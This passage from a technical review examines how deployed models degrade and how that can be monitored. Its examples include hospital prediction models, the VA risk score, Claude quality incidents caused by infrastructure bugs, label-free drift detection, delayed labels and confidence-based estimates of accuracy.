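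The patients seem to have changed very little, so the study can't show how much harm a large change in patients would do. In System A, for example, the share who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%.

A second problem is that missing inputs and miscalibration both increased over time, and any two things that increase together will correlate. Kopanitsa's pooled regression adjusts for time, but 18 to 24 months of data per system isn't much for separating a real link from a shared trend. There could also be a common cause. Staff on an overcrowded ward might fill in records late, and their patients might also be sicker than the records suggest. Kopanitsa therefore treats the results as associations, not causes.

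The claim that operational signals give early warning also needs care. Kopanitsa tested whether missing or late data in one or two earlier intervals went with poor calibration afterwards, and reports that it did. But Kopanitsa doesn't say how many weeks of warning a hospital would have had, and describes the signals as appearing "before or alongside" the decline. A signal that appears alongside the decline is still useful if outcomes take weeks to arrive.

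All four systems belong to one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised them, so outsiders can't check the results against what is known about a particular product. Staff also acted on the predictions, which may have changed some of the outcomes. The study had no newly trained model for comparison, so it shows degradation but not how much of it was excess loss.

Even so, few studies follow live systems this closely, and one reason may be that few people plan to. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

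### Separating time from data infrastructure

A hospital model makes predictions from patients' records, so its expected loss can rise because the patients or their outcomes change, because the hospital records their condition differently, or because the model itself changes. Kopanitsa's associations suggest a change in recording, but an older study measured the effect of such a change directly.

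*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined a model that predicts infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* among inpatients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The team had trained it on a research database, which receives records from the hospital's main system after a delay of a day to a week and cleans them up. That delay was too long for live use, so the team built a faster pipeline that delivers data within eight hours, and ran the model on it from July 2020 to June 2021. No clinician saw the scores, so the model couldn't influence the outcomes.

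Afterwards, the team extracted the same patients' data again from the research database. This gave them three results to compare:

| Data | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live pipeline | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows are from different years but the same infrastructure, and the last two are from the same period but different infrastructure. AUC rose by 0.005 from the earlier year to the later one but fell by 0.016 with the move to the live pipeline, a net loss of 0.011.

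According to the abstract, the gap was "primarily due to infrastructure shift and not temporal shift". That fits the AUC figures but not the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Nearly all of the deterioration in the Brier score, 0.023 out of 0.026, was attributed to temporal shift. The AUC result is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056. With only 188 infections among 26,864 hospital stays, a wide interval was to be expected.

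The Brier scores are oddly high. Only 0.7% of patients became infected, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.007, far better than 0.163. Ötles and colleagues used each patient's highest daily risk score as the prediction, and these predictions must have been much too high to serve as probabilities. With so few infections, the Brier score here mainly measures how high the predictions were. They were somewhat higher in the second year, but this is weak evidence that the relation between inputs and infections had changed.

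Comparing individual inputs is more useful. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 20% differed between the two pipelines in more than 1% of cases. Most of these differences had little effect, and the two sets of risk scores had a correlation of 0.9. To find which differences mattered, the team used data from the first half of the live period and replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the research version. Replacing the patients' medication history raised AUC from 0.769 to 0.787, by far the largest gain. The live pipeline had to assemble that history from two databases and relied on codes for "inpatient" status that staff can revise later.

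A problem with the admissions data feed also delayed some of the inputs from mid-December to February, and the model failed to run on 10 days of the study. The live and research scores differed by more than 0.5 for 46 patients, 41 of whom had been in hospital during many of the days when the pipeline failed.

The live pipeline differed from the research database from the first day, so most of its effect is not degradation in the sense used so far. A hospital that compares live performance with a validation result from cleaned-up data may think its model has declined since deployment, when the model never performed that well in live use. This could explain some of the early drop in Kopanitsa's study, though probably not the further decline after the first six months. The broken feed is an exception, because the fault began during deployment.

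*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a small but significant drop in AUC when a hospital began using a model that predicts deaths after surgery. The original data included outpatients, while the live version covered only inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so leaving them out probably made the remaining patients harder to rank by risk.

### The sepsis model that lost its diagnosis codes

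The best-known hospital example of degradation also involves a change in how staff recorded information. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied how the performance of commercial sepsis models would change over time. The vendors, Epic and Dascena, don't publish their models, so the team built its own versions from the inputs each vendor was known to use. The team used data from about 50,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, training the models on 2008–2010 and testing them on later periods.

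| Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, recurrent neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Dascena's inputs, recurrent neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, recurrent neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
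| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

By the last period, the first model was barely better than guessing. The main cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which gives every diagnosis a new code. Nine of the model's inputs, including diabetes and heart failure, relied on diagnosis codes. The model had been trained on the old codes, so it could no longer identify these conditions.

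When the team removed the codes and retrained, the neural network's score fell by 0.045 instead of 0.204. The codes had been of little use to the network. When the team mixed patients from all years for training and testing, it scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. Logistic regression's score fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else must have caused its decline.

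One possible cause is a change in how the definition of sepsis worked in practice. The team counted sepsis as starting around the time when doctors ordered both antibiotics and tests for infection, if the patient's organs were also failing. Over the decade, staff took fewer samples for these tests in a patient's first ten hours in intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Two equally sick patients could therefore get different labels depending on the year. Models that relied mainly on vital signs, which the hospital kept measuring in much the same way, held up better.

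The switch of codes shows that P(Y|X) can change when no patient's risk has. Suppose 30% of patients have diabetes and 10% of them develop sepsis, compared with 4% of everyone else. While the old codes are in use, a patient without a diabetes code has a risk of 4%. After the switch, all patients seem to lack the code, so the risk for a patient "without diabetes" becomes

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%

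This is concept drift by the definition used here, though only g has changed. A table translating between the old and new codes would undo it without retraining.

Yang and colleagues tested rebuilt models on historical data, and they warn that the results don't directly describe Epic's or Dascena's products. A hospital might also have retrained its model or translated the codes. But performance has dropped suddenly after software changes elsewhere. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) cite earlier work in which a new health-record system in 2008 coincided with abrupt falls in AUC for models that predict deaths in intensive care.

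### A national risk score and a fall in hospital admissions

Sometimes the outcome a model predicts becomes rarer. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses for more than five million people a year to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The department built the model on data from 2016 and deployed it in January 2019. The researchers used the original model to recalculate the scores for every year from 2016 to 2020.

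The department treats roughly the top tenth of scores as high risk. Of the people in this group at the end of 2016, 18.3% died or entered hospital within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those in the group at the end of 2020. This drop amounts to about 18,000 more false alarms. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018, and dated the main changes to the pandemic.

They also identified 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted markedly, such as the numbers of outpatient visits and hospital stays. They then retrained the model on the 2016 data without the inputs that had shifted most or had the strongest effects, but this didn't reduce the decline.

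The paper's figures suggest that nearly all of the decline in the proportion of correct alarms came from a drop in deaths and hospital admissions. The share of all veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, and the score caught about 48% of these people in both years. If it had caught exactly the same share, with a tenth of all veterans still in the high-risk group, the proportion of correct alarms would have fallen to 14.4% just because there were fewer cases.

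The extra false alarms matter for a quality measure that counts how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. But the score ranked people about as well as before. A new model might give better probabilities but would find fewer true cases in the top tenth.

### How fast do clinical models decline with age?

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measures how models decline with age by testing an old model and a new one on the same year's cases, as described earlier. The models predict whether mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, will attempt suicide within a year. Their inputs are counts of 103 kinds of diagnosis, medication, procedure and test, plus demographics. The records run from 2005 to 2021, so they include the change in diagnosis codes and the start of the pandemic.

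After two years, a model trained on all earlier years together had lost an average of 5.1% of a new model's advantage over guessing. After eight years, it had lost 12.1%. If the new model had an AUC of 0.80, the old model's AUC would be about 0.785 after two years and 0.764 after eight. Models trained on a single year lost more than 17% after eight years.

The paper's method, ADAPT, limited the losses to 2.6% and 7.7%. It fits one model per year, treats mixtures of these yearly models as possible futures, and discards the mixtures that predict current cases badly. It then chooses the model that does best in the worst of the remaining futures. A more cautious method, which guarded against every mixture, lost only 5.2% after eight years, but it started with the lowest AUC. A small loss can therefore make a poor model look durable, as relative error can in the 2022 study of AI aging.

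The team also tested the Boston models at Duke University's hospitals, where the single-year model lost 11.5% after two years, compared with 2.6% for ADAPT.

Part of the measured aging may be due to the amount of training data. A model trained on all years up to 2020 uses data from more patients than one trained on all years up to 2012, so it would probably do better even if nothing had changed. The study also measures only AUC, so it can't show the loss of calibration that Kopanitsa found most prominent. None of the models was in live use.

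As a rough comparison, Kopanitsa's four systems lost 6–19% of their original advantage over guessing in less than two years, a faster decline than the 5.1% loss for the Boston model trained on all years. But Kopanitsa compared each system with its own past, so the figures include any increase in task difficulty. They may also exaggerate the drop if the validation data were cleaner than the live data.

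### When the software around a language model changes

For a hosted language model, users see only the answers. The provider can change the model, the servers or the hidden instructions without changing the product's name. The rule that a frozen model's expected loss depends only on P(X,Y) no longer applies, because the system itself has changed. If h₀ is the system at deployment and h_t the system now, the total change is

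R_t(h_t) − R_0(h_0) = [R_t(h_t) − R_t(h_0)] + [R_t(h_0) − R_0(h_0)]

The first bracket is how much changing the system affects results on today's questions, and the second is how much changing the questions affects the original system's results.

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. The company's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), places one bug between 5 August and 4 September and another between 26 August and 5 September, and credits detailed user reports with helping to find them. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults from the company's later technical report: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude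 Performance Issues* (2025), the decline at first looked like normal variation.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of the technical report, gives figures for the routing fault, which affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its worst. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request sent to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, which made the reports look contradictory.

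A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes weeks of complaints on public forums, including one from a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. VentureBeat reports that this complaint drew on logs, how Claude used its tools, and how often users had to correct it. Such corrections are crude ground-truth labels.

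Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the quality complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the model's API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses had made the program look frozen. In the company's own tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much faster responses. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The change was a deliberate trade-off, but users who kept the default got worse answers while it was in place.

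On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later step of the session. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive as it gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices. Code reviews and automated tests did not catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

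On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing beforehand had found no problem. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, and two models scored 3% lower on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Both accounts come from the provider, and outsiders can't inspect the servers to confirm them. They also cover only the faults that somebody eventually found. Providers can also change the model itself. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. This doesn't show that the model had got worse, because some answers may have changed from wrong to right, and language models often vary their answers at random.

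### Would input-drift statistics have revealed the faults?

Statistics on the inputs would have revealed the hospital faults more readily than the language model ones:

| What changed | How people found it | Would a comparison of old and new inputs have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis codes at the Boston hospital | Retraining without the codes | Yes, the old codes disappeared |
| Delayed admissions feed in Michigan | Days when the model failed to run, and a later comparison with research data | Yes, as late or missing values |
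| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | User reports | No, but test results for each type of server could have |
| Odd characters in Claude's answers | User reports | No, but a count of unexpected characters in the answers could have |
| Poorer choice of responses | User reports | No |
| Less reasoning by default | User reports | No, and a drop in reasoning length would not have shown whether users minded |
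| Earlier reasoning deleted at every step | User reports | Only if the inputs included everything sent to the model, not just the users' messages |
| Instruction to keep answers short | User reports, then broader tests | Not from users' messages, and shorter answers were the purpose of the change |

The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning also raised running costs. Claude normally reuses stored text from earlier in a session, which costs less than processing it again. The bug prevented this, and Anthropic believes that is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

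A more direct way to check whether a system has changed is to give it the same test questions every day. Because the questions and right answers stay fixed, a lasting fall in the score must come from a change in the system. For the same reason, the test can't detect concept drift.

But even this test can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a system normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and a fault lowers that to 60% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. A fall that small would reach twice the standard error only with about 250,000 test questions. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the score falls by 3.2 points, and about 600 questions would be enough. The test questions also have to be processed the same way as real ones. A test that always starts a new session would never trigger a bug that appears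 only after an hour's break.

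## What can be observed when labels are late or missing?

Without ground-truth labels, a monitor can detect changes in a model's inputs, but it can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Late labels reveal such drift, but by then the model may have made thousands more predictions. Labels can also mislead. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and when doctors treat patients a model flags, the treatment can prevent the predicted outcome and make a correct prediction look wrong.

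The wait for labels is often long. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts it at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve.

### Why some concept drift leaves no trace

A monitor without labels receives the inputs x₁, …, xₙ of recent cases and the model's predictions h(x₁), …, h(xₙ). It may also use the model's confidence and some random numbers U. It turns all this into a score T and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold c. Because the model is frozen, its predictions and confidence depend only on the inputs, so

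T = f(x₁, …, xₙ, U)

for some function f. Now suppose that P(Y|X) changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The labels play no part in f, so T has exactly the same distribution as before, and

P(alarm after the drift) = P(T > c) = P(alarm without any drift)

A monitor that gives a false alarm in 5% of months will therefore raise an alarm in 5% of the months after the drift too. This is true however severe the drift is and however many cases the monitor receives. Combining several monitors doesn't help, because the combination is just another function of the same inputs. (If cases depend on each other, the distribution of the whole sequence of inputs has to stay the same, not just that of a single case.)

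Nguyen and colleagues also prove a limit of this kind. In experiments on ten datasets, they changed the relation between inputs and labels without changing the inputs. In nine of the datasets, the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but the AUC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its value when nothing had changed. The tenth can't be a real exception and presumably reflects chance or a side effect of the set-up. Changes in class proportions barely affected accuracy, but the monitor detected them wherever they shifted the inputs substantially.

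Solozobov suggests watching for disagreement between several models, and considers this the most promising way to catch fraudsters who change their methods but keep their transactions looking normal. The proof also covers this method if all the models are frozen, because their disagreement is then a function of the inputs. The disagreement can respond to a pure change in P(Y|X) only if at least one model has learned from newer labels.

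### Which changes are detectable?

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, studied when a change is detectable before the labels arrive. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, present the four possible cases as a table:

| | P(Y∣X) changes | P(Y∣X) stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) changes | Observable | Observable |
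| P(X) stays the same | Unobservable | No drift |

Calling the top row "observable" is a little generous, because a monitor can detect only the change in P(X) and raises the same alarm whether or not P(Y|X) has changed too. Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, summarise Žliobaitė's result more carefully, saying that unlabelled data can reveal concept drift if the drift is related to a change in P(X). A monitor will raise a false alarm if only P(X) changes and will miss the drift if only P(Y|X) changes. False alarms can be very common. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for input drift was highly significant but none of the results mattered in practice.

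Concept drift often affects the inputs too. When mortgage rates rise, applicants may report higher monthly debts and default more often. To learn anything about defaults from the debts, the lender has to know how the two changes are related. Krempl and Spiliopoulou describe an approach called drift mining, which learns this relationship from old labelled data and then uses it to update the model from new unlabelled data. The relationship could also change, and the lender couldn't check this until the labels arrived.

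Another way to weaken the limit is to assume that only certain changes are possible. Under label shift, for example, only π, the share of defaulters, can change in the formula

P(X) = π P(X|Y=1) + (1 − π) P(X|Y=0)

If defaulters and reliable borrowers have different profiles, a change in π must change P(X). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* uses this assumption to estimate the new class proportions from a model's predictions. Suppose a model flags 60% of defaulters and 10% of reliable borrowers. With 5% defaulters, it flags 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5% of borrowers. If the flagged share rises to 15%, the lender can solve the same equation for π and conclude that 10% of borrowers will default. This works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as it flags the two groups at different rates. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification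 data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) uses the same assumption to detect a change as unlabelled cases arrive.

Since label shift usually changes P(Y|X), this is a way to detect one kind of concept drift without labels. But a covariate shift, such as a rise in applications from people with missed payments, could also have raised the flagged share to 15%. The lender can't tell the two shifts apart from the flagged share alone, so its conclusion depends on which one it assumes. Other methods estimate a model's performance under further assumptions or add a few labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, uses one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones.

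### Eleven years of loans

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club, made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a logistic regression model on the 2008 loans and applied it unchanged to each of the next ten years. Two of the four monitors used the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in banking. It sorts cases into bins and compares the share in each bin before (pᵢ) and after (qᵢ):

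PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

A shift from an 80/20 to a 50/50 mix of groups A and B, for example, gives a population stability index (PSI) of about 0.42. Solozobov calculated one PSI for the inputs and another for the model's scores, with an alarm threshold of 0.25 for each. The other two monitors measured the model's confidence.

To create pure concept drift, he switched the recorded outcome of 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards. The switches did not change any of the four measures in any of the ten years. In 2013, the PSI was 1.890 for the inputs and 1.029 for the scores, with or without the switched labels. If a model was wrong about 20% of loans and the switches were random, switching a quarter of the labels would raise its error to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%.

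The differences were exactly zero because the monitors processed the same records twice and never used the labels. Solozobov recognises this and calls the result a "structural verification", a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors. He got the same result on 590,540 online payments in a companion fraud study, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). These tests illustrate the proof but add little support to it.

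Even without any artificial change, the PSI of the inputs was above the threshold in every year from 2009, and all four monitors were in constant alarm from 2012. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. A lender using this system in 2013 would have had the maximum severity score of 1.000 whether or not somebody had added noise to the inputs, switched a fifth or a quarter of the labels, or both. Solozobov calls this a stress test because he compared every year with 2008. A lender that updated its reference year would probably get fewer alarms, but they would still not show whether P(Y|X) had changed.

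### A fall in precision without a reliable alarm

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) created concept drift by weakening one specific cause of the outcome, a less crude method than switching labels at random. They started with a survey of mental health among technology workers and a model that predicts from 22 inputs whether a person has sought treatment. They estimated which answers influence which others, fitted a regression for each answer that has causes in the data, and used these regressions to generate artificial respondents.

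The team then imagined that people whose mental health interferes with their work increasingly try to help themselves instead of seeking treatment. They halved the strength of the link between interference and treatment in 20 equal steps. Everything else stayed the same, so the distribution of the inputs didn't change.

The model's precision, the share of its "yes" predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Tests on the three most important inputs showed no significant change at any point. A monitor that looks for unusual combinations of inputs never raised an alarm either. A third monitor raised an alarm whenever the distribution of any input had moved by more than a fixed threshold, which happened at 14 of the 21 stages, counting the starting point.

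Lafrance and colleagues write that no label-free detector raised an alert, which these 14 alarms contradict. But they are right that the alarms were not a response to the drift, since the drift did not affect the inputs. With 22 inputs to check, some are likely to look different by chance. If the inputs were independent, even a test with a 5% false-alarm rate per input would give at least one false alarm about two thirds of the time. Someone watching this monitor would have seen frequent alarms and had no reason to connect any of them with the model's predictions.

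Labels alone wouldn't have helped much either, because the overall share of people who sought treatment differed significantly from the original at only one stage. Detecting the drift requires matching each label with the prediction for the same person.

A simulation like this can show in advance which relations a model depends on, but it can't detect drift in live use. When the team weakened the links from each of the next four most important inputs by up to half, precision never stayed below 0.70 for three stages in a row. Early labels would therefore be most useful for the link between interference and treatment.

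### What does waiting for labels cost?

Lafrance and colleagues also simulated a detector that gets labels, but late. It raises an alarm when precision is more than five percentage points below its starting value. They assumed 300 new people a day and 500 per stage, so each stage lasts about 1.7 days and the whole simulation about 35 days. The last two columns below extend their timetable beyond the end of the simulation:

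| Label delay | First alarm in the simulation | Day of first alarm if the simulation continued | Extra predictions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stage 6 | 10 | 0 |
| One week | Stage 10 | 17 | 2,000 |
| One month | None | 40 | 9,000 |
| One year | None | 375 | 109,500 |

The simulation was too short for the detector to raise an alarm when labels were delayed by a month or a year, although the paper emphasizes the lack of alarms. With a one-month delay, only the labels from the first three stages had arrived by the end, and precision had not yet fallen much in those stages. The detector would have raised an alarm five days after the simulation ended. The harm from the delay depends on how many predictions people rely on in the meantime.

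The alarm at stage 6 may also have been partly due to chance. Precision recovered to about 0.75 over the next three stages, and the alarm became permanent only at stage 10. Each stage included roughly 280 "yes" predictions, so precision would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points.

### How many labels does a test need?

Suppose a model's accuracy was 90% and has suddenly fallen to 85%. The lender wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time if accuracy is still 90%, and detects the fall 80% of the time if it has happened. For a known starting accuracy p₀ and a new accuracy p₁, the number of labels needed is approximately

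n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For this example,

n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

If the lender gets 10 labels a day, it takes about 25 days to collect them. With a label delay of 30 days, the first label from after the fall arrives on day 30, so the lender can detect the fall after about 55 days. Smaller falls take much longer:

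| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed | Days to collect them | Days in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 7 | 37 |
| 85% | 252 | 25 | 55 |
| 88% | 1,470 | 147 | 177 |

Whether the lender should try to get labels sooner or get more of them depends on the size of the fall. Cutting the delay to 15 days would save 15 days in every row. Doubling the number of labels to 20 a day would save 3 or 4 days for the largest fall, but about 74 days for the smallest.

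These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the labels come from a random sample of cases, the lender knows the original accuracy exactly, and it runs the test only once. A lender that tests every day needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and therefore more labels. A gradual fall in accuracy also takes longer to detect than a sudden one.

Rare outcomes greatly increase the number of labels needed to detect a drop in performance. To detect a drop from 90% to 85% in the share of defaulters its model catches, the lender needs about 252 defaulters. If 5% of borrowers default, that means about 5,000 loans, or 500 days at 10 labels a day.

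### How detectors cope with late and missing labels

Alencar and colleagues tested 16 detectors on seven kinds of artificial data stream. Each stream had 100,000 cases and four changes, and the team repeated every test 30 times. In one set of tests, every label arrived 10,000 cases late. Most detectors still found all four changes in most of the streams. In one stream, ADWIN found all four and raised no other alarms, with a median delay of 10,032 cases. The late labels accounted for 10,000 of those cases, so ADWIN needed only about 32 labels from after each change to detect it.

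When 99% of the labels never arrived, ADWIN still found all four changes in the same kind of stream, but it raised a median of 348 alarms, about one for every three labels it received. ADWIN's statistical bound should prevent most false alarms, so the experiment's set-up may be partly responsible. A detector that raises hundreds of alarms will find four changes partly by luck. A simple rank test found every change in every stream, but it raised well over 1,000 alarms each time.

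STUDD compares a model's predictions with those of a second model trained to imitate it, and needs no labels during monitoring. In a typical run, it missed every change in five of the seven kinds of stream when labels were late, and in all seven when labels were missing. This is expected from the proof when changes affect only the labels, because both models' predictions depend only on the inputs.

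In one of the team's examples, a system that replaced its model after every alarm was 81% accurate with immediate labels and 66% accurate with late ones. Late detection doesn't account for all of this loss, because training the replacement models also had to wait for labels.

### When only some cases get a label

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The Lending Club data, for example, cover only accepted applications. So however long a lender waits, its labels may never reveal a change among the people it rejects.

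Suppose a model approves 70% of applicants, of whom 5% default, and rejects 30%, of whom 60% would have defaulted. Its accuracy over all applicants is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%

Local employers then start hiring, and only 10% of the rejected group would now default. The model still rejects them, so its accuracy falls to

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%

The lender still measures an error rate of 5% because it has labels only for the people it approved. The repayment data has not changed, even though the lender has lost many good customers and those customers have lost access to credit.

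Krempl and Spiliopoulou describe a similar problem in systems that choose which cases to label. To save money, such a system may request labels only for the cases where the model is least certain. If the correct answers change in a region where the model is confident, no labels are collected there and the errors go undetected. They recommend sampling from the whole range of inputs. For the lender, this would mean granting some loans at random to people it would normally reject. Of 20 such loans, about 12 would have defaulted before the hiring boom and about two afterwards, so a small sample could reveal a change this large. But the lender has to accept those 12 defaults while the model is still right.

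The delay can also depend on the label itself, and Krempl and Spiliopoulou note that this may distort estimates of the class proportions. A lender that defines repayment over two years learns of a default when it happens, but must wait the full two years to confirm that a loan was repaid. Suppose 5% of borrowers default, spread evenly over that period. After six months, 1.25% have defaulted and no repayments have been confirmed. If the lender counts only the loans with a known outcome, its default rate is 100%. If it treats all the others as repaid, the rate is 1.25%, which could be mistaken for a large improvement.

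A fair comparison uses loans of the same age. For example, the lender can compare the share of this year's borrowers who defaulted within six months with the same share for last year's. This gives the lender some information 18 months before the final labels arrive. Early defaults are not determined by the application form, so the limit on label-free monitoring doesn't apply to them. But they would not reveal a change that affects only later repayments.

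### When a prediction changes the outcome

In medicine, a correct prediction can look wrong because doctors act on it. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a dangerous complication, and 40 of them would have it without treatment. Because of the warning, doctors treat all 100, which halves their risk, and only 20 have the complication. The model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, although its predictions were right and helped prevent 20 complications.

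The model may also seem unable to rank patients. If another 100 patients have a predicted risk of 20% and receive no treatment, 20 will also have the complication, so the two groups will appear equally at risk based on their labels.

Recalibrating the model on these labels could be dangerous. The hospital would lower the predicted risk for patients like the first 100 to 20%, and doctors might then stop treating them. If they did, 40 of the next 100 such patients would have the complication.

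Treatment can also hide concept drift. If the risk without treatment rises from 40% to 80% and treatment still halves it, 40 out of 100 treated patients will have the complication. This matches the model's prediction of 40%, so the model looks well calibrated even though the untreated risk is now twice its estimate.

If treatment isn't among the model's inputs, it causes concept drift, like the unrecorded mortgage rate. In this case, though, the model helped cause the change.

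Ötles and colleagues avoided this problem in Michigan by hiding the scores from clinicians. That works in a trial, but a hospital can't hide the scores of a model it wants to use. Treatment may explain part of the miscalibration in Kopanitsa's System A, whose predictions became too high for high-risk patients. But the predictions also became too low for low-risk patients, which successful treatment of the high-risk group would not explain.

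Recording who was treated would help a hospital separate the two effects. The hospital would still need comparable untreated patients to estimate what would have happened without treatment, and such patients are hard to find if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags.

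## How can lost quality be estimated without labels?

A lender can estimate its model's current error without new labels if it assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. Some methods estimate an error rate, while others only raise an alarm when the model seems less reliable. When the model is frozen, all of these methods miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as proved earlier. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) accept the same limit for their own detector in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*.

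### Averaging the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own prediction. If a loan model predicts "will repay" with a probability of 0.9, and its probabilities are right, it will be correct for about 90% of such applicants. The average confidence over n new cases therefore estimates accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ)

Confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give an estimated accuracy of 75%. If the next applicants get 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the estimate falls to 60%. Four cases are too few, because even with perfect probabilities the real accuracy on the first four would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With 400 such cases, the standard deviation would be about 2 points.

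The lender can use the same probabilities to estimate other measures, such as precision. If the model flags three applicants as likely defaulters, with risks of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the lender should expect 2.1 of them to default, which gives an estimated precision of 70%.

Average confidence is a good estimate of accuracy under covariate shift if the model's probabilities are right for every combination of inputs. Suppose the model predicts that everyone will repay, with a correct confidence of 95% for group A and 75% for group B. When the mix of A and B goes from 80/20 to 50/50, average confidence and accuracy both fall from 91% to 85%. If the model instead gave everyone a confidence of 91%, it would be right on average before the shift, but the estimate would stay at 91% when accuracy fell to 85%.

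If only P(Y|X) changes, the model's confidences stay the same, so the estimate for the first four applicants would still be 75%, whether the true accuracy for such people was now 90% or 40%.

### Average thresholded confidence

Many models, especially neural networks, are overconfident, so their average confidence is too high. Garg and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses only the order of the confidences. Suppose a model is right about 80% of a labelled validation set. The lender picks a threshold t so that the least confident 20% of those cases fall below it. If 35% of new applicants fall below t, the estimated error is 35%. In symbols, the lender chooses t so that

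P₀(c(x) < t) = R₀(h)

and then estimates the new error as P₁(c(x) < t).

The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold will keep matching the error rate, even if the model is wrong about some cases above it. A covariate shift can break that match. In the example with groups A and B, the original error is 9%, so t cuts off the least confident 9% of applicants. They all belong to group B and make up 45% of it. After the move to a 50/50 mix, 22.5% of applicants fall below t, but the true error is 15%. Averaging correct confidences would have given exactly 15%.

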